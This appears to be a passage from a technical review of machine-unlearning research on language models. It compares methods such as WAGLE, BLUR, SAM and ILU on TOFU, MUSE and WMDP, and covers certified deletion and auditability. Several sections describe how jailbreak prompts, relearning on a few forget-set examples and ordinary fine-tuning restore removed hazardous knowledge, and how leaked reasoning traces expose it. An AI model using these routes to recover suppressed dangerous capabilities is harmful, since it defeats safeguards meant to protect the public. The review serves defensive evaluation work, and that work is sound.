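Selecting weights by magnitude, which worked for image classifiers, almost completely prevented forgetting. This limits how far the 2023 result on sparsity extends, although the experiments differ. In 2023, pruning set the unselected weights to zero, while here they kept their trained values and could still store what the model was supposed to forget.

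WAGLE barely improved efficacy over the dense model, and even a random selection came close. It did improve utility, but LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights, improved it more, with slightly lower efficacy. The efficacy score includes the same kind of forget quality as in *SOUL* and a membership score that keeps rising as the forgotten text looks less like training data. A model can score higher on both by overshooting.

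Tuning may matter more than weight selection. In the *SOUL* experiments, ordinary NPO with AdamW kept an average utility of 0.853 on the same six measures, with 16.00% accuracy on the forgotten authors. WAGLE with NPO kept 0.619, with 13.63% accuracy. Both used the TOFU version of LLaMA2-7B-chat, but λ was 5 for ordinary NPO and 1 for WAGLE, and other settings may have differed. Outperforming a dense model at λ = 1 does not show that WAGLE would beat a well-tuned one.

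The safety test used Zephyr-7B-beta and WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. PO was unsuitable because the forget set consists of plain texts, with no questions for the model to refuse. GradDiff with WAGLE lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.9% to 32.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the model scored 55.3%, down from 58.2%.

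GradDiff without WAGLE lowered biology accuracy to 33.9%, but its MMLU score was only 44.6%. Adding WAGLE lowered biology accuracy by less than two more points and kept the MMLU score, which measures general knowledge, almost eleven points higher. That is a substantial gain for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability without ruining the model. The WMDP score does not establish that the capability is gone, though, because a model that picks the wrong option may still be able to explain the material in its own words.

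### Putting forgetting first

Reisizadeh and colleagues express their proposal to put forgetting first as a two-level problem:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\; r(\theta)\quad\text{where}\quad \Theta=\arg\min_{\theta} f(\theta)$$

The lower-level problem is to find every model that minimizes the forget loss f. The upper-level problem is to choose, from among those models, the one with the lowest retain loss r. This formulation rules out forgetting less to preserve utility.

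The paper's toy example is less persuasive than it first appears. The forget loss |θ − 1| + |θ + 1| is at its minimum for every θ from −1 to 1, and the retain loss (θ − 2)² is lowest at 2, so the two-level answer is θ = 1. The paper contrasts this with a weighted sum of the two losses, which gives 2 when the forget loss has no weight. But the weighted sum also gives 1 whenever the weight on the forget loss is at least 1.

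The better argument comes from watching the gradients during training. When they ran NPO on MUSE's news articles, the two gradients pointed in conflicting directions most of the time, and the combined update kept switching between favouring one loss and the other. BLUR removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient:

$$u=\gamma\nabla f+\nabla r-\frac{\langle\nabla f,\nabla r\rangle}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}\,\nabla f$$

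The remaining part of the retain gradient is perpendicular to the forget gradient, so a small enough step along it neither helps nor hinders forgetting. The parameter γ sets the strength of the forgetting step.

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the average squared size of the forget gradient shrinks as 1/√T over T steps, provided the losses and gradients are bounded and the gradients change smoothly. Training therefore settles at a point where the forget loss is locally flat, though the loss there may not be the lowest possible. The proof gives no bound on the distance from a retrained model, so BLUR is not certified unlearning.

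One version of BLUR uses the losses from RMU, an existing method that pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random direction. On WMDP, this version lowered biology accuracy to 26.9%, compared with 31.2% for RMU, with almost identical MMLU scores of 57.0% and 57.1%.

Later tests were less favourable. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) ran BLUR with NPO on TOFU five times with different random seeds. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, utility varied widely between runs and averaged 0.089, compared with the 0.55 that Reisizadeh and colleagues had reported for the same model family and size. When it had to forget 1%, utility was intact, but the model still gave the old answers an average probability of 0.676.

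BLADE reverses the order of priorities by first taking several steps to repair retained knowledge and then one small forgetting step, with a penalty that grows whenever the retain loss exceeds a limit. Its forget loss raises the model's uncertainty about each token (a word or piece of a word) until it is high enough. On the 10% task, its utility was 0.593, about the same as a retrained model's 0.591.

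The order may not be the main reason for this success. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested each design choice on the Harry Potter books. Putting forgetting first reduced the combined score from 0.823 to 0.506, but removing the repair steps reduced it only to 0.819. Removing the growing penalty reduced it to 0.233, and replacing the forget loss with NPO reduced it to 0.009.

The combined score can also rank an approximate method above retraining, which is the exact way to remove data. On the 10% TOFU task, BLADE scored 0.803 and the retrained model 0.677, because the score keeps rising even when the old answers are already less probable than they would be after retraining. The score is therefore a sensible measure of removing a capability but a flawed measure of removing data.

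Work on optimizers has meanwhile moved towards managing the conflict between the forget and retain gradients. *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps one running average for what the two gradients have in common and separate averages for how each differs from it. On the 10% TOFU task with Llama 2 and a refusal objective, adding the two losses gave an overall score of 65.91. Alternating between forget steps and retain steps raised it to 72.57, and DualOptim+ reached 73.25, so most of the improvement came from alternating.

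The separate averages helped more when the task was to remove Llama 3's existing knowledge of real people. With an objective that makes the model uncertain, alternating scored 66.49 and DualOptim+ scored 73.13. Zhong and colleagues did not compare their method with SOUL.

*Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) finds that a simpler optimizer can make unlearning more robust when somebody later retrains or quantizes the model. It compares second-order, first-order and zeroth-order optimizers, the last of which estimate the gradient only from changes in the loss.

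## Checking whether removed knowledge can return

A developer who says that a model has unlearned something could be claiming any of three things, and each needs different evidence. Ordinary question sets can support the claim that the model no longer answers questions about the topic. Showing that the model matches one never trained on the data requires a model retrained without that data for comparison, or a proof about the unlearning algorithm. Showing that the knowledge will stay gone when somebody tries to bring it back requires attacking the model, and even many failed attacks don't rule out that a better one would succeed.

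The word "unlearning" covers all of these. In 2026 some researchers argued that people overuse it and should distinguish it from "untraining". The distinction is useful if "untraining" means undoing the effect of particular training examples, since a model can be untrained on the Harry Potter novels and still be able to summarize their plots.

### What a certificate covers

Certified unlearning gives a precise meaning to matching a retrained model. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, use a definition based on differential privacy. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data, Z the part to delete and U the unlearning algorithm. For every set S of possible models,

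$$P\big[U(A(D),D,Z)\in S\big]\;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\,P\big[A(D\setminus Z)\in S\big]+\delta$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or the reverse.

This bound also covers anything people later do to the model. For example, an attack that further trains the unlearned model can succeed at most about 2.7 times as often as the same attack on a retrained one. This is a strong assurance for somebody who wants a personal record deleted, but a much weaker one for a developer worried about viruses, because the retrained model might still have the dangerous knowledge or relearn it quickly.

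Mu and Klabjan's method saves a copy of the model K steps before the end of training. When a deletion request arrives, it returns to that copy, repeats the last K steps without the deleted data, and adds random noise to every weight. The required standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma=\frac{2mG\,h(K)\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\epsilon},\qquad h(K)=\Big(\big(1+\tfrac{\eta Ln}{n-m}\big)^{T-K}-1\Big)(1+\eta L)^{K}$$

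Here m of the n training examples are deleted, T is the total number of steps and η is the step size. G is an upper limit on the size of any example's gradient, and L is an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change. Rewinding to the start is the same as retraining, with K equal to T and no noise.

Rewinding only part of the way may not reduce the noise much. If ηL is 0.01, training takes 1,000 steps and the deleted share of the data is tiny, h(K) is close to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1.01ᴷ. Repeating 500 steps then reduces the noise by less than 1%, and halving it takes about 930 steps. Repeating the same fraction of the steps reduces the noise more when training is shorter or the steps are smaller.

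The theorem assumes that G and L hold for every setting of the weights, and that the developer trained with plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. Developers usually train language models on small batches with optimizers such as AdamW, so the guarantee does not directly apply to those models. None of Jia's unlearning methods has such a certificate, and Proposition 2, from the pruning work, involves no noise to hide the remaining difference.

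### Why the final weights cannot prove deletion

Even with a valid theorem, an outsider needs some way to know that the developer really ran the algorithm. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting the finished model cannot settle this. (The Jia in that paper is Hengrui Jia, not Jinghan Jia.)

Their objection rests on data forging, which is possible because each training step follows the average gradient of a small batch, and different batches can have almost the same average. An auditor who recomputes the steps has to allow for small errors because rounding varies between hardware, and a forged step can fall within that margin. The same model could therefore have been trained with or without the deleted example.

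Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of an algorithm, and that the only claim a developer can offer for audit is that it ran a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny. They suggest verifiable computation, which lets someone check that a program ran as stated.

The argument is convincing against definitions that rely on closeness between weights. It applies only partly to certified unlearning, whose definition already compares the outputs of two algorithms, though the developer must still show that the right one ran. The argument has no bearing on whether a model can help someone culture a virus. If the model gives a correct answer, it still has that capability, whatever the training records contain.

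*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions based on retraining as generally not auditable. It partly avoids this problem by replacing the unknown retrained model with a statistical test of independence. Passing the test and meeting a condition on utility together imply approximate unlearning in the older, retraining-based sense. This makes the result easier to check, but it doesn't show what the developer did.

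### Adversarial prompts

*Rethinking Machine Unlearning* had called for adversarial tests, and Jia and colleagues included a small one in *SOUL*. They asked each model the questions about TOFU's forgotten authors again, this time using jailbreak prompts. With GradDiff, the SOUL-trained model's accuracy rose from 10.25% to 16.00%, or 23 more correct answers out of 400. With NPO, accuracy rose from 16.00% to 20.00% for the SOUL-trained model and from 16.00% to 25.00% for the AdamW-trained one.

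SOUL therefore held up better with NPO. The GradDiff comparison is harder to interpret because the AdamW model stayed at 72.25% and had unlearned so little that there was not much to recover. The prompts were also fairly weak, since nobody had optimized them against these models. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not comprehensively test robustness to a range of jailbreaks or to unlearning targets that change over time.

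### Training against relearning

Relearning is the return of removed knowledge after a little further training. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, a paper on which Jia is joint first author, try to prevent it with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Ordinary unlearning can stop at a point where the forget loss is low but rises steeply nearby, so a small change to the weights undoes the work. SAM looks for a point where the loss stays low all around:

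$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

The inner maximization represents an attacker who can move the weights by up to ρ. At each step, the method moves the weights by ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the original weights, together with the usual retain gradient. To a first approximation, this adds ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖ to the forget loss, which penalizes steep slopes.

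They set ρ to 0.01, which is very small for a model with seven billion weights. Changing every weight by 0.00001 moves the model a distance of about 0.84. Real fine-tuning can easily move the weights further than the attacker imagined in training does, so the defence depends on the flat region extending well beyond ρ.

The main test used Zephyr-7B-beta and the WMDP biology questions, which the original model answered with 64% accuracy. Fan and colleagues then trained each unlearned model for one epoch on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set and averaged the results over five random draws. The table converts their scores into accuracy, so lower is better except in the last column.

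| Method | Before relearning | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | MMLU before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 42% |
| GradDiff | 27% | 55% | 63% | 64% | 43% |
| GradDiff with SAM | 28% | 35% | 55% | 56% | 46% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 63% | 64% | 57% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% | 57% |

After relearning from 20 examples, the model trained with NPO alone regained 45% of its lost accuracy, while the model trained with NPO and SAM regained about 11%. With 60 examples, the NPO model regained nearly all of it and the model with SAM about three quarters, so SAM slowed relearning in this test more than it prevented it.

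The protection SAM provides also depends on the unlearning method. SAM gave little protection to RMU, the method that did the least damage to general knowledge. NPO with SAM resisted attacks best but scored 42% on MMLU, compared with about 58% for the original model. Fan and colleagues suggest that RMU is more vulnerable because it changes only three layers, while an attacker can change every layer in the model.

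Memorized text came back more readily. On MUSE's news articles, the word-for-word recall score was 58.29 before unlearning and 0 after NPO, with or without SAM. Relearning raised it to 56.57 without SAM and 51.47 with it. On the Harry Potter books, the score was 99.56 before unlearning, and after relearning it was 67.52 without SAM and 58.38 with it.

SAM did better against adversarial prompts. Automatically optimized prompts recovered a significant amount of WMDP accuracy from the NPO model but none from the NPO model with SAM. Fan and colleagues found that plain NPO barely changes the first few words of an answer, which may make the model easier to jailbreak, while SAM changes those words too.

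### Surviving ordinary fine-tuning

Knowledge can also return when nobody intends it. Companies often fine-tune a model for their own purposes, and this can undo unlearning even when the new data has nothing to do with the removed material. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, a paper that Jia co-authored, add a penalty meant to prevent this:

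$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\,\Big\lVert\nabla_{w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;D)\big|_{w=1}\Big\rVert_2^2$$

Here ℓ_u is the usual combination of forget and retain losses, and D is a fine-tuning dataset unrelated to the forget set. The number w is a hypothetical scaling factor on the model, fixed at 1. The penalty is small when changing w slightly would not improve performance on D. This is meant to make later fine-tuning less likely to disturb the changes made by unlearning.

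This requirement is modest because it restricts only one number, and the model can still have large gradients in billions of other directions. The case for the method, called ILU (invariant LLM unlearning), therefore depends on experiments.

Wang and colleagues used grade-school maths problems as D, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on six tasks, including news classification, film-review sentiment and paraphrase detection. They trained until performance on each task levelled off, and averaged WMDP biology accuracy over three points during fine-tuning. RMU's accuracy rose from 32% before fine-tuning to an average of 58%, close to the original model's 64%. When RMU was combined with ILU, accuracy rose only from 32% to 35%, and the model learned the new tasks about equally well. NPO's accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, while NPO with ILU stayed at 44%.

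Five of the six tasks were not used in the penalty, so the protection did extend to new data. Using three datasets in the penalty worked no better than using one. On a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ILU matched TAR, an earlier defence that simulates tampering during training, but took about 118 minutes to train compared with TAR's 7,442. Plain NPO took 15 minutes but was nine points less robust.

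ILU is weaker against an attacker who has examples of the removed material. After one epoch of training on 60 such examples, accuracy rose from 32% to 46% for RMU with ILU, and from 32% to 64% for RMU alone. RMU with SAM reached only 40% in this comparison, but Fan and colleagues reported 60% for the same combination, model and number of examples. Different training settings probably explain this 20-point difference. Because it is much larger than the six-point gap between SAM and ILU, the ranking of the two defences is uncertain.

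Wang and colleagues explain ILU's success by the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights. With NPO, fine-tuning partly reversed the change made by unlearning. The two changes had a cosine similarity of −0.41, where −1 means exactly opposite. With ILU, the similarity was 0.09, so the changes were almost perpendicular. But with ILU, the movement was also more similar to ordinary fine-tuning of the original model (0.36) than it was with NPO (0.16), which by their own reasoning should be a bad sign. This makes their explanation less convincing than the robustness results themselves.

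### Knowledge left in the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which Jia also co-authored, shows that unlearning can suppress the final answer but leave the knowledge in the trace. The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini read the trace for each WMDP question. A trace counted as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one.

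Their method, R2MU, extends RMU from the forget text to the model's reasoning about it. R2MU splits the forget text into segments, has the model reason about each one, and pushes the representations of that reasoning towards a random vector too. Another loss term keeps the model's representations of worked maths solutions close to the original, so that it doesn't lose its ability to reason.

| Model and method | Traces that leak | Correct final answers | Average reasoning score |
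|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 72.49% | 61.82% | 52.74% |
| Llama 8B, RMU | 19.71% | 30.71% | 49.47% |
| Llama 8B, R2MU without the maths term | 1.02% | 32.44% | 0.00% |
| Llama 8B, R2MU | 1.02% | 30.87% | 52.63% |
| Qwen 14B, original | 86.46% | 75.73% | 65.71% |
| Qwen 14B, RMU | 31.18% | 30.64% | 48.88% |
| Qwen 14B, R2MU without the maths term | 0.79% | 31.04% | 16.86% |
| Qwen 14B, R2MU | 0.00% | 30.71% | 63.00% |

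DeepSeek trained both models to reason. RMU and R2MU look equally good when judged by final answers alone, so the usual WMDP score does not show the difference between them. Instructing the model to skip its reasoning barely helped, and 18.85% of the Llama model's traces still leaked after RMU.

A trace with irrelevant content passes this test, even if it is nonsense. *REDaCT* (2026) raises this problem and reports that reasoning collapsed on 95% to 100% of forget-set questions in its experiments. After unlearning, the model frequently failed to produce a complete and coherent trace. A collapsed trace may be acceptable for a question about weapons, but a model that had never learned the material would reason normally towards a wrong guess.

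R2MU has no formal guarantee, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether attacks or later fine-tuning would bring the reasoning back.

### Rewarding safe reasoning instead

*Beyond SFT*, Jia's first-author paper on reasoning models, leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model uses it. Jia and colleagues train the model with reinforcement learning, using a separate reward model to score the responses it writes. The score covers both the reasoning trace and the final answer, so a refusal that follows dangerous reasoning should not receive the full score.

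They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on three sets of safe examples. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses risky requests, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.26 before safety training. It scored 0.25, 0.41 or 0.59 after fine-tuning, depending on the examples, and 0.66 after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B started at 0.40 and scored between 0.29 and 0.51 after fine-tuning and 0.58 after reinforcement learning. Reasoning scores mostly held steady or improved, although Qwen3-8B fell from 59.53 to 58.33 on graduate-level science questions.

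Much of the inconsistency in fine-tuning came from the choice of examples. Reinforcement learning used prompts from only one collection, STAR-1, which also gave the best fine-tuning results. When both methods used STAR-1, their scores on AttaQ, another safety test, were close, at 0.78 and 0.76 for the DeepSeek model. The results show an advantage for reinforcement learning across models, but not that it would be equally reliable with poorer prompts.

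In a separate experiment, R2MU also used STAR-1, raising the Llama model's average safety score from 51.70% to 83.97%. The two papers used different safety tests and mostly different models, so their scores do not show which approach is safer. Reinforcement learning is not designed to remove knowledge, and Jia and colleagues did not test it against targeted attacks or on models above 8 billion weights.

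### Partial removal as a layer of defence

Despite these failures, a developer may still want unlearning as one safeguard among several. An attacker who can only send prompts cannot retrain the model, and NPO with SAM has had encouraging results in prompt tests. If customers are allowed to fine-tune the model, ILU could make them less likely to restore hazardous knowledge by accident. The developer could also screen the customers' training data for the removed material.

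This defence is much weaker once the weights are public. Anyone can then keep training the model for as long as they like, and 60 examples were enough to restore most of the lost accuracy in Fan and colleagues' strongest model. Unlearning also adds less protection if the same jailbreak defeats both it and the refusal training, a possibility these experiments did not examine.

Wang and colleagues cite *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, by Fazl Barez and colleagues (2025), on the difficulty of removing dual-use knowledge, which has both harmful and legitimate uses. Somebody developing a vaccine may need the same virology as somebody planning an attack, so removing it could hinder legitimate work. But a capable model that retains this virology may be able to work out some of what unlearning removed.
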